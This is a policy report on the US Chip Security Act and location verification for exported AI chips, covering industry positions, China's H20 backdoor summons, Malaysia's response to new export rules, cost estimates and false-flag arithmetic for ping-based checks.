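Large cloud companies had less to fear from the bill than chipmakers did. The July 2025 draft would have let a US-headquartered company certify that it still controlled its chips, which would suit a firm like Google that runs its own data centres abroad. Google nevertheless belongs to the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), as does OpenAI. By its own count, ITI represents 80 companies (Flynn, 2026, *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*). In a September 2025 letter, it said it was giving its members' collective opinion rather than any one company's position,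 so membership alone does not establish what Google or OpenAI thinks of location checks.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, openly broke with the group. In early September 2026, ITI asked the Armed Services Committees of both chambers to remove three export-control bills, including the Chip Security Act, from the annual defence bill. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic supported all three and ended its membership. ITI replied that Anthropic was leaving because of the "broad consensus position" of the other members. Anthropic has a commercial interest as well as a security argument, because Chinese AI companies compete with it and smuggled chips help them do so. Nvidia makes money by selling chips, while Anthropic buys computing power, so their incentives would differ even if they agreed about the technology.

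Support also came from companies that hoped to sell location checks. On 18 June 2026, six firms wrote to congressional leaders to endorse the bill (Perlo, 2026, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*). They called its requirements "technically feasible" and predicted that verification would bring chipmakers faster export approvals, larger deals and access to new markets. The signers included GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis. GeoComply verifies customers' locations for companies such as Amazon Prime Video and the betting firm FanDuel, so it has experience with people who falsify their location.

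NBC News noted that these three signers would likely benefit from the new requirements. Their experience gives some weight to the claim that location verification is feasible. Their forecast of higher chip sales deserves less weight, because Nvidia, not GeoComply, would lose orders if the forecast were wrong.

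## Would location checks cost US chipmakers the trust of foreign buyers?

Opponents of the Chip Security Act predict that foreign customers will avoid American chips that report their location. Supporters predict that the checks will increase exports, because Washington will approve more sales if it knows where the chips go. Neither prediction has much evidence yet. Opponents most often cite China, where regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking functions less than three months after the bill was introduced.

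### The H20 summons

In mid-July 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia expected strong demand. It had just ordered 300,000 more from its manufacturer, TSMC, according to a Reuters report cited in DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*.

On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security warned on its WeChat account that some foreign chips, devices and software might contain deliberate backdoors, and suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems. Ten days later, the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia.

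The regulator's statement, translated in full in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), gave two reasons for summoning Nvidia: US lawmakers had called for exported chips to include "tracking and location" features, and American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the H20's "vulnerabilities and backdoors" and hand over supporting documents. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) says the first reason apparently refers to the Chip Security Act. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) made the same connection, describing Senator Cotton's bill in its report.

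The regulator did not name the experts or offer evidence that anyone could track an H20 or turn it off. Engineers had demonstrated a ping-based check on an H100, which gave the claim about tracking some basis. There was much less basis for the claim about remote shutdown, since the locks researchers had proposed were not ready.

Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them" (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*). David Reber repeated the denial in a blog post a few days later. *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (MLex, 2025) described the post as an attempt to reassure Chinese regulators as well as the public.

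The legal risk to Nvidia was small at first. A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs put the likely maximum fine at 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. The bigger threat was a formal cybersecurity review. In 2023 the same regulator reviewed Micron, a US maker of memory chips, and failed the company in under two months. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to stop buying from Micron, and private companies that were still free to buy its chips became wary of doing so.

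No such review of the H20 immediately followed the summons, but on 10 August a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV called the chip "neither environmentally friendly, nor advanced, nor safe" and reminded consumers they could choose not to buy it, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media* (2025). Two days later, a Bloomberg article listed by the Hoover Institution reported that China was urging companies to avoid the H20.

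### Did the bill cause the backlash?

Geopolitechs thought the American plans for location verification were the regulator's key reason for getting involved. The wording of the summons supports this, as does its timing, the week after the White House endorsed exploring location checks in its AI Action Plan. However, the bill was not close to becoming law. Tang noted that it had not moved in Congress since May. No chip that Nvidia was selling in China had to report its location.

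Beijing also had reasons unrelated to tracking to discourage purchases. The CCTV-affiliated account complained about the H20's performance and energy use. American officials had said publicly that the H20 was not an advanced chip and that selling it could slow Huawei's growth in China, and Geopolitechs attributes a sharp rise in Chinese scepticism to these remarks. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* describes a government wary of US control over its GPU supply and cool towards AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's. The regulator could already shut out an American chipmaker, as the Micron case showed two years before the Chip Security Act was introduced.

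The best evidence about Beijing's motives comes from its treatment of the H200 in 2026, after Washington allowed sales to approved Chinese customers. In July, Chinese officials told companies they might be able to buy limited quantities for training AI models but should prioritise Chinese processors for inference, which means running finished models. Approvals could total fewer than 200,000 chips. The Information reported these details, and AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) summarises them.

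A ping works equally well on both kinds of chip, so the distinction would do little to prevent tracking. It makes more sense as industrial policy, because it reserves a large market for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers while AI developers get hardware they cannot yet buy at home. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) quotes analysts who similarly saw the policy as a way to temporarily ease a shortage of training chips while the government still aims at self-sufficiency.

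The first H200 chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), the US licences allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of each allowance had to stay outside mainland China. Beijing let these chips in a month after news emerged that senators would add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which suggests that fear of location checks was not driving its decisions.

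By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. The article, which AsiaOne carried, attributes Beijing's reluctance to concern about dependence on US technology and does not mention tracking. The 600,000 figure is uncertain. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the third quarter. That would pay for perhaps 100,000 chips, so most of the stockpile would have to come from other sales. Nvidia has since stopped shipping these chips to China.

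Cotton's bill was probably a convenient justification for a policy Beijing already wanted. It still hurts Nvidia, because Chinese officials who want companies to buy from Huawei can now quote American legislators. Some companies may also have taken the warning about tracking seriously for their own reasons. Nobody knows how many H20s Nvidia would have sold without the bill.

In its later statements too, Beijing seems to object in much the same terms to any US control on chips, whether or not it involves tracking. In July 2026 Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, responded to plans to add three bills to the defence bill: the Chip Security Act and two others that would restrict China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Liu accused the United States of politicising trade and warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing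 denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In November the foreign ministry called a new set of US licensing rules "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*).

### The prediction about other buyers

Chips with location checks would be sold mainly outside China, since US rules exist largely to keep the best chips out of China. The effect of the checks on those sales is harder to predict.

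*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes the fullest case that location checks could cost US chipmakers the trust of foreign buyers. It argues that if buyers associate US chips with built-in enforcement, governments and companies in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe may look for suppliers that seem more neutral. Chipmakers in France, Germany, the Netherlands or Israel could then win customers without having a better product. Beijing could also present even a limited tracking requirement as American overreach and encourage nonaligned countries to reconsider US suppliers.

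This chain of events is plausible, but CSIS supports it mainly with analogies. Its only example from the chip trade is the H20 summons, and it names no buyer outside China that has refused a chip over location checks. Most others who predict a loss of trust are sellers or their trade associations. They may hear complaints that customers would not make in public, but they also have an obvious interest in making this prediction. Chinese commentators do too, including the experts quoted in CTILS's *Experts* (2025), who said that proven backdoors would badly damage Nvidia's business worldwide.

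European designers would also struggle to offer chips free of US rules. The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to certain foreign-made chips because they are made with US technology. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS has kept the rule's worldwide scope for advanced chips. A Dutch or French AI chip might therefore come with some of the same obligations as an Nvidia chip.

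### Malaysia's response to a stricter rule

There is more evidence about how a foreign government reacts to tighter US control in general, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) recently imposed a measure much harsher than a location check. On 19 November 2026 it began to require licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS exempts buyers with US headquarters or a US parent company if exporters meet certain reporting requirements, and threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other penalties.

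The rule gives the US government a veto over a Malaysian company's future purchases, while a location ping would reveal only roughly where the company keeps the chips it already has. If foreign buyers were ready to abandon US hardware over sovereignty, Malaysia in November 2026 would have been a likely place to see it.

Malaysia's government has mostly cooperated so far. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told data centre operators to comply (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). His ministry planned to notify all 117 approved data centre projects once Washington formally communicated the requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). The deputy minister promised that customs would help review chip shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip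 shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

Malaysia has a lot to lose, because investors have put nearly $100 billion into its data centres since 2021. They reacted quickly to the new rule. Shares in MN Holdings, a company in the sector, fell by as much as 19% on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). Investors would have had less reason to sell if they had expected Malaysian data centres to switch easily to Chinese chips.

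Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the US chip export rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). His objection was about who may do business in Malaysia, so a location check that applied equally to every chip owner would not raise that problem, though he might object to it for other reasons.

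On 1 December Johari asked the United States for a list of the companies importing advanced Nvidia chips, so that Malaysia could stop the chips from being sent on to other countries, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that he told parliament the authorities were struggling to enforce the rules because they lacked proper records of chip customers. A location system with a registry would hold those records, so the Malaysian government may have a reason to welcome one, provided that Washington shares the data. If US officials alone could see where every chip in Malaysia was, the system might look more like surveillance.

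This is still weak evidence about location checks. The rule was two weeks old when Johari made his request, and nobody had publicly asked him whether he would accept location pings. Governments also do not speak for every customer. A bank in Kuala Lumpur may worry more than the trade ministry does about an outsider's software on its servers.

### Complaints and commitments elsewhere

The complaints reported elsewhere are mostly about lost business. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (이, 2026) reported concern in South Korea that the November rule would hurt Samsung's contract chipmaking and the country's chip-packaging companies, because it narrows a fast route for handling orders from designers in third countries. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quoted the complaint "It will definitely hurt business" about Nvidia's new limit on how much revenue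 foreign cloud companies may earn from China.

Some Gulf buyers have accepted conditions in return for chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, from the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, from Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Both had to meet what the department called rigorous security and reporting requirements. In its announcement, the department did not say whether these included location checks, so the approvals show only that two large, state-backed buyers were willing to report to Washington to get the chips.

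### The claim that checks would widen exports

Supporters of the bill argue that location checks would help with the sales that worry Washington most. In an October 2025 letter to the commerce secretary, Senator Cotton proposed that the department work with willing companies to put anti-diversion software and firmware on chips shipped to Malaysia (Senator Cotton's office, 2025). US and Malaysian officials could then give those shipments priority customs clearance. Cotton argued that less smuggling would mean more business for American companies in Southeast Asia.

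He also noted in his letter that Malaysia had begun to act on its own, citing a July 2025 report that Malaysia would require permits for trade in high-end US chips. He presented the country as a good place to test new methods and "iron out implementation details". This plan is more modest than the mandate in his own bill because only willing companies would take part.

CSIS opposes a mandate but recommends a similar voluntary scheme, in which trusted companies that verify their end users could buy US technology under simpler conditions. Both sides therefore accept that a buyer who can prove where its chips are might deserve easier access, but they disagree about whether verification should be optional.

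The logic is sound for licences that BIS requires to prevent diversion. An official deciding on a sale to a little-known cloud company in Johor has to guess whether the chips will stay there. Regular location reports would not remove the risk, but they would let the official approve a first batch and wait for evidence before approving a second. A company could build a record this way, which would help honest newcomers most. Large American cloud companies need this less because they are already exempt from the new licence requirement.

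Yet BIS has so far used other means to separate safe buyers from risky ones. Its November exemption depends on where a buyer is headquartered and on reporting by the exporter. The rule's summary includes no comparable exemption for chips with location checks. If the agency had included one, a Malaysian company could have competed on more equal terms with an American rival nearby, and supporters of the checks could have cited a real example.

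Location checks also cannot address BIS's other main concern, remote access. The same rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold in a unit of processing performance, which works out at roughly 760 H100s. The rule thus restricts much of the rental business that Chinese companies had been using legally. To decide on such a licence, an official would need information about the data centre's customers as well as the chips' location.

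Supporters are therefore probably right that checks could make some exports easier to approve. But a buyer benefits only if Commerce decides to count the checks in the buyer's favor, and the May 2025 bill merely asked the department for recommendations. A buyer deciding whether to accept a check would want a firmer commitment.

### Comparisons with other exports

CSIS compares chip controls with the F-35 fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have backed away from buying the jet or reconsidered, partly because they worry about US control through its software. The comparison shows that allies take this kind of dependence seriously. But CSIS also lists rising costs and a wish for strategic autonomy among the countries' reasons, so it is hard to tell how much the software mattered. An air force also depends on its supplier for decades of updates and parts. A location check adds little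 to the power a chipmaker already has over its customers through ordinary software updates.

CSIS's other comparison, the Clipper chip, is closer in one respect, because foreign companies advertised the privacy of their alternatives. Those companies could supply a substitute immediately because anyone with enough skill can write encryption software, but very few companies can make a chip that competes with Nvidia's.

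Machine tools are a better comparison than either. Factories use them to cut metal precisely, and governments control their export because the tools can make parts for missiles or centrifuges. DMG Mori, a large Japanese-German manufacturer, warns customers in its brochures that a machine may contain a security function that disables it if someone moves it after installation. Only DMG Mori or its distributor can restart the machine, and they may refuse. This function does far more than report a location, and it is close to the geofencing that Congress has been careful not to order. DMG Mori has nevertheless kept selling around the world.

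That case is encouraging for supporters, but nobody knows how many customers DMG Mori has lost over the function. A machine tool handles drawings of parts, whereas an AI chip may process medical records or military intelligence, so a buyer has more reason to worry about any remote connection to the chip. Buyers who accept a Japanese lock may also object to an American one if they trust the US government less.

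### Huawei as an alternative

Foreign buyers who distrust American chips would need another supplier, most likely Huawei. People who warn that location checks would erode trust are usually worried that buyers would switch to Huawei.

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year, and that most or all would go to companies in China. Three times as many H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026. Kessler had an interest in showing that export controls worked, and his figure is now old. Transformer reported that China hoped to triple its AI chip production in 2026, so Huawei can probably make far more today.

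Chinese companies seem to want more computing power than Chinese chipmakers can provide. At the end of October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server sold on the mainland for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), roughly triple its price a year earlier, a source told Reuters in a report carried by AsiaOne. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia product that US rules allow. A university with close military ties bought H200s in October although it is on a US blacklist, according to procurement records described in *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026). A Saudi company that wanted Huawei's chips would have to compete with these buyers unless Beijing prioritized exports.

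The buyers closest to Huawei paid high prices for Nvidia's hardware even though their own regulator had accused Nvidia of American tracking. The chips they bought were not subject to mandatory location checks, so the purchases do not prove that these buyers would accept such checks, but they do suggest that a check would have to worry buyers a great deal to outweigh the difference in quality.

That difference is larger outside China. Chinese chips have yet to match the capabilities of the H200, according to Reuters, and buyers in Europe or the Gulf can order Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H200, or later ones. Chris Miller, the author of *Chip War*, told Transformer in 2025 that Blackwell was "still far better than anything that China can produce domestically". Switching would also carry a legal risk, because BIS warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips could violate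 US export rules. A government that is uneasy about American access to its data centres may be no more comfortable with Chinese access.

Huawei is therefore a weak alternative in the short term, so a sudden loss of sales is unlikely. The danger is more serious over five or ten years. CSIS points out that Beijing used earlier export controls to justify heavy investment in Chinese chipmakers such as Biren and Moore Threads. James reports that domestic chips were already taking over the Chinese market by the time the first H200s arrived. If Huawei eventually has good chips to spare, customers who resent American checks will be able to buy from it instead, and each new US control will give them another reason to switch.

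### Evidence that would decide the question

Nvidia's total sales are a poor measure of foreign buyers' trust. As long as demand exceeds supply, the company can sell any chips one buyer refuses to another. Its sales in China are an even worse measure, because the US and Chinese governments both restrict them.

Public tenders and cancelled orders would be more informative. If government buyers in Europe or the Gulf began to exclude chips that report their location, or demanded a discount for them, the opponents' prediction would be coming true. Nvidia has begun to require location checks of some customers, and it could compare their later orders with those of similar customers without the requirement. Outsiders would see the results only if Nvidia published them, which it would be more likely to do if they supported its case.

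The supporters' claim that location checks would widen exports is easier to test. BIS now has to decide on licence applications from five countries for the same kinds of chips. It could make location checks optional, then compare processing times, refusal rates and the number of chips approved with and without them. If verified buyers got neither faster answers nor larger shipments after a year, the claim would look unfounded. If they clearly did better, foreign companies would have a commercial reason to ask for the checks.

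## What would a mandate cost, and how much smuggling would it expose?

Published estimates for a ping-based system range from less than $1 million in total to about $12.5 million a year. Even the top figure is about a fortieth of the $510 million worth of servers that allegedly went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. The system's own servers and software would probably cost less than investigating every chip that fails a check. Even with a fairly accurate check, most of those chips could be where they belong.

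### What the estimates include

The lowest estimate comes from IAPS, which in 2024 expected a software-only scheme to cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. In a 2026 IAPS paper, Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware alone would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. That range matches an IAPS estimate that Transformer reported in 2025, of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each. Over five years, the later figures total roughly $13 million to $63 million.

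Part of the increase comes from using more servers. In 2024 IAPS thought several dozen would be enough to show that chips were outside China. The price per server also matters. At $25,000 a year each, $1 million would pay for only ten servers for four years, so the 2024 figure makes sense only if landmarks can be much cheaper.

Landmarks might be cheap to run on rented cloud servers. The engineers who demonstrated the method on an H100 used Google's, and the unsigned technical outline recommends renting from cloud providers to save money. But the outline also advises against data centres that send traffic over a private backbone network, which can add delay, and large cloud companies often run such networks. A cheap landmark could therefore cast suspicion on more chips that are where their owners say they are, and investigating those chips could use up the savings.

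CSET's September 2026 report described the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". Its researchers compared pings with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, modelling each method's cost and the expected number of diverted chips it would detect. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario.

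This result is strong because it does not depend on a single guess about the inputs. But it only ranks the two methods, so pings could beat inspections every time and still not be worth the money. CSET is cautious about the "ultimate net value" of pings.

| Source | What the figure covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS, 2024 | A software scheme, including several years' maintenance | Under $1 million in total |
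| Avellar and Grunewald, 2026 | Firmware development | Under $1 million |
| Avellar and Grunewald, 2026 | A network of landmark servers | $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year |
| CSET, 2026 | Location verification as an enforcement tool | "Feasible but non-trivial" |

Pings probably do so well in the comparison because their cost hardly grows with the number of chips. A network of 100 servers that pinged each of a million chips 20 times a day, using one landmark per ping, would send about 230 pings a second, or around two per server. With twice as many chips, each server would still send fewer than five a second. Inspectors, by contrast, have to travel to every new data centre.

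### Who would pay

Avellar and Grunewald propose that chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD write the firmware and set up the landmarks. Even $12.5 million a year, spread over a million chips, comes to $12.50 per chip, and each chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Chipmakers could absorb that or add it to the price without many buyers noticing.

Other costs would fall on people who do not make chips. Data centre owners would have to let the pings through their firewalls and report when they sold or scrapped hardware. Exporters would have to ask customers about failed checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would need investigators, and possibly a registry of where each chip belongs. The administration has requested $450 million for the whole bureau in fiscal 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think it would still be short of resources. The most expensive landmark network would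 cost less than 3% of that request, so the servers are unlikely to make a mandate unaffordable.

Congress may not get an official cost estimate until after it has voted. Huizenga's June 2026 amendment would have the Commerce Department analyse the potential costs and then recommend feasible, cost-effective mechanisms.

### CSET's verdict and advice

CSET expects location checks to help enforcement by generating leads and raising smugglers' costs, though it thinks overlooked shortcomings limit their value. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the added cost could deter some smuggling, but that exactly how much it would deter is "unknowable". He also said enforcement cannot stop all smuggling, so the aim is to find and break up large rings before they divert more chips.

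Pings can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. A chip moved from central Singapore to the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, less than 20 miles away, might seem not to have moved, although it had changed country and perhaps owner. A move to Shenzhen would be much easier to notice.

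CSET recommends that BIS first let each responsible company choose its own form of verification, rather than require pings from the start, so that the industry could develop and test several. After a trial period, BIS could mandate whatever had worked best or leave the choice open. This is a sensible answer to the trade associations' complaint that the technology is untested, and the trial would produce evidence that BIS would lack if it imposed a mandate immediately.

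Companies could choose any method that met CSET's four criteria, but Feldgoise said that only pings and physical inspections currently do. Avellar and Grunewald would probably add the mail-in check. The limits on this choice matter because a company that wanted to hide something would presumably choose the weakest method allowed.

CSET's second recommendation is to make a single party responsible for each chip's intended location, even if the chip changes hands several times. That party could be BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party. It would have to know where the chip should be, verify that the chip was there, and report any chip that was not.

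Current law makes no single party responsible for a chip through every resale. As Avellar and Grunewald explain, Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what happens to chips after a distributor resells them, unless they know that the reseller intends to divert them. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire (2026) writes that other Nvidia customers reportedly kept supplying Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company accused of smuggling, after Nvidia had stopped. Huang told senators that he could not be held accountable for whom his customers sold to. If one party had been responsible for those chips throughout, it would have had to record each resale, and someone would have had a reason to ask about the buyer.

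CSET would also have an independent organisation, certified by BIS, run the landmarks and the servers that collect the reports. Whoever runs the landmarks decides in practice which replies are too slow, so a chipmaker in that role would have a conflict of interest, because it would be deciding whether to report its own customers. Avellar and Grunewald would give chipmakers that role. Their plan may be quicker, since chipmakers already know their hardware and would not have to wait for BIS to certify anyone. CSET's plan is better for a permanent system, because the Megaspeed affair has left few people in Washington willing to trust what a chipmaker says about a large customer.

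### What could be running within a year

Avellar and Grunewald limited their August 2026 paper, republished in September, to measures that BIS, exporters or auditors could put into practice in about a year, twice as long as the first version of the Chip Security Act allowed. They specify who would carry out each step. For pings, chipmakers would update the firmware and build the landmark network, and BIS would periodically ask exporters or owners to have their chips contact the nearest landmark.

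They recommend using the methods in layers. Pings would run continuously as the first line of detection. If something looked wrong, an auditor could ask for a live video tour. Because inspections cost the most, inspectors would visit only the riskiest buyers and those whose video tour had not settled the question.

The inspectors would also have to be harder to fool. During the inspection in the Super Micro case, one of the defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald propose that companies name their representatives in advance and that inspectors check those people's credentials on arrival. Inspectors would also test whether the servers work.

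Pings cannot track a chip between the factory and the data centre, so the paper pairs them with document checks. An auditor would choose a random sample of chips and trace each one through its invoices, shipping records and warehouse receipts. Companies could upload these files to an online platform, where language models could do much of the reading. But smugglers can forge documents, and the paper rates this check's effectiveness as low. It would work best for confirming that US companies were not selling directly to banned customers.

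Exporters could run several of the checks instead of BIS staff, and so could outside auditors if BIS accredited them. No such accreditation system exists yet, and setting one up would take part of the year.

### How many flags would be right

The value of a lead depends on how often leads turn out to be right. Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that a system monitors a million exported chips, of which smugglers have diverted 2%. It flags 95% of the diverted chips for investigation, but also 3% of the chips that are where they should be.

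- Of the 20,000 diverted chips, the system flags 19,000 and misses 1,000.
- Of the 980,000 other chips, it flags 29,400.

Investigators would receive 48,400 flags, and only about 39% of them would identify diverted chips. The check has a low error rate for both diverted and legitimate chips, but legitimate chips outnumber diverted ones 49 to 1, so there would be more false flags than correct ones.

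Let p be the share of chips that smugglers have diverted, d the share of diverted chips that the check flags, and f the share of other chips that it flags. Then:

share of flags that are right = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

The table keeps d at 95% and changes the other two.

| Chips diverted | Honest chips flagged | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
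| 2% | 3% | 19,000 | 29,400 | 39% |
| 0.9% | 3% | 8,550 | 29,730 | 22% |
| 4.8% | 3% | 45,600 | 28,560 | 61% |
| 2% | 1% | 19,000 | 9,800 | 66% |
| 2% | 50% | 19,000 | 490,000 | 4% |

The second and third rows assume the 2% is proportionally as uncertain as Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling, whose 90% range runs from less than half its median to more than twice it. The rate in the last row is plausible, since it is about what IAPS feared from its vacuum-speed test. If a regulator flagged every chip that failed that test, investigators would have far more cases than they could handle.

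In the original example, an official who treated each flag as a violation would be wrong six times out of ten, so a flag alone should not be grounds for a fine or the loss of an export licence. Flags are still very useful for deciding which chips to inspect. An inspector who picked chips at random would find a diverted one 2% of the time, while one who checked flagged chips would find them almost 20 times as often.

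The workload would depend on how the flagged chips are grouped. If an analyst spent two hours on each flag, 48,400 of them would keep about 48 people busy for a year, and BIS has 299 enforcement positions to cover every kind of controlled product. But chips sit together in data centres, where one congested connection can make thousands of them reply slowly, and one phone call might explain them all. If the flagged chips were in groups of 1,000, investigators would have about 48 sites to look into. If they were in groups of 100, there would be 484 sites, about a quarter of the number of end-use checks that BIS completed in fiscal 2025. A front company with a large data centre would therefore take fairly little work to investigate, while dozens of small shell companies would take far more.

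Repeating the check would also help. The unsigned outline recommends comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only if suspicious readings persist. If the system required failures on two different days, and one day's result didn't affect the next, it would flag 18,050 diverted chips and only 882 others, so 95% of the flags would be correct.

Real results would be worse than that, because some causes of delay persist. Congestion may clear overnight, but a data centre whose internet provider routes traffic indirectly will keep failing the test. For those sites, the outline suggests tracing the signals' path, or asking the internet provider about it, before opening an investigation. Adding another landmark nearby might solve the problem permanently, for $25,000 a year or less.

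The 95% detection rate is the assumption most likely to be wrong. It doesn't account for how smugglers would respond, such as by keeping chips offline or faking replies with extracted keys. The 1,000 chips missed in the example could therefore belong to the most capable buyers, such as a military laboratory, which may be the buyers the US government most wants to find.

CSET's trial period would be a good time to replace the invented rates with measured ones. BIS could measure the false-flag rate by pinging several thousand chips in data centres that inspectors had just visited. To measure the detection rate, it would have to pay people to try to fool the location checks.

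### Where a chip is and who uses it

Sceptics object that even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip. Joseph Hoefer, a government relations strategist, argued in Tech Policy Press in May 2025 that a chip's location means little without that information. He expected honest companies to spend time and money on unproven tracking systems and false alarms, while sophisticated smugglers kept hiding behind shell companies. He wanted Congress to focus on who buys the chips and how they use them, with better vetting of customers and closer oversight of resellers and cloud companies.

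Megaspeed is good evidence for his view. According to McGuire, who relies partly on New York Times reporting, its ownership passed to a new Singaporean company in November 2023, about three weeks after the United States blocked chip sales to companies headquartered in China. Megaspeed had no customers, no experience of running data centres and $5.7 million in cash at year's end. It then won a commitment from Alibaba, borrowed billions of dollars and bought chips without needing a licence, because on paper it was Singaporean. Grunewald says it bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

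Carefully checking the company's ownership and bank balance might have stopped the first sale, whereas a location check would have flagged nothing while the servers stayed where they were. The objection has grown stronger since the November 2026 rule, because the legality of a large group of chips in Malaysia can now depend on who is renting it.

The bill's supporters reply that a failed location check can be worth investigating even if it doesn't prove smuggling. AI Frontiers presented the checks as a way to notice suspicious activity and direct scarce investigators towards it. US export law already uses leads of this kind. BIS publishes a list of "red flags", such as an order that does not fit the buyer's business, and an exporter who sees one must ask questions, even though it does not prove an offence. A failed location check could be another red flag. Honest orders sometimes raise the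 existing flags too, and few people would reject the list for that reason.

This answers the complaint about false alarms but not the one about rental, because a rented chip that stays in place produces no lead. Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem in Iraq, which Avellar and Grunewald cite as a warning about relying on inspections. In the late 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on inspecting individual facilities and failed to detect a secret weapons programme. It then began to assess everything it could learn about a country's nuclear capabilities.

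Avellar and Grunewald therefore add checks on users. Before a sale, exporters would search company filings for hidden owners, and auditors would confirm that the searches were done properly. After a sale, auditors could examine how much computing power a cloud company supplied to each customer. They rate all these checks as only moderately effective, and the cloud audits are relatively intrusive. The cloud audits would give an outsider commercial information that a ping doesn't reveal, so some buyers may dislike them more than location checks.

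Location records would still have been useful in the Megaspeed case. Senators repeatedly asked Huang how many chips had gone to the company, and McGuire found his answers evasive. McGuire wants investigators to go through the records of Nvidia and all its customers to find out how many chips went to which data centres in Southeast Asia. A registry backed by regular pings would have given them much of that information at the start, though they would still have needed Megaspeed's own records to find out who had rented the chips.

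## How did the bill change on its way through Congress?

The Chip Security Act of May 2025 would have required the Commerce Department to impose location checks on exported AI chips within 180 days. The version that Representative Huizenga offered for the annual defence bill in June 2026 extends the deadline to a year and allows site audits instead of remote checks. It also lets the department decide how strict most of the system will be. Congress had not passed the Act by 4 December 2026, but the Act was close to becoming part of the defence bill.

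### Three versions compared

The table compares the bill as introduced (reproduced by AGORA), the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved on 26 March 2026, and Huizenga's June amendment. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critical blog post, quotes the main passages of the committee version. A "destination of concern" is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce adds.

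| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exported chips need | Mechanisms that "implement location verification" | A mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip was diverted to a destination of concern | Same as March |
| Accepted methods | Any kind of mechanism that verifies location | Site audits, attestations by companies, pings or other methods | Same as March |
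| Main deadline | 180 days | One year | One year |
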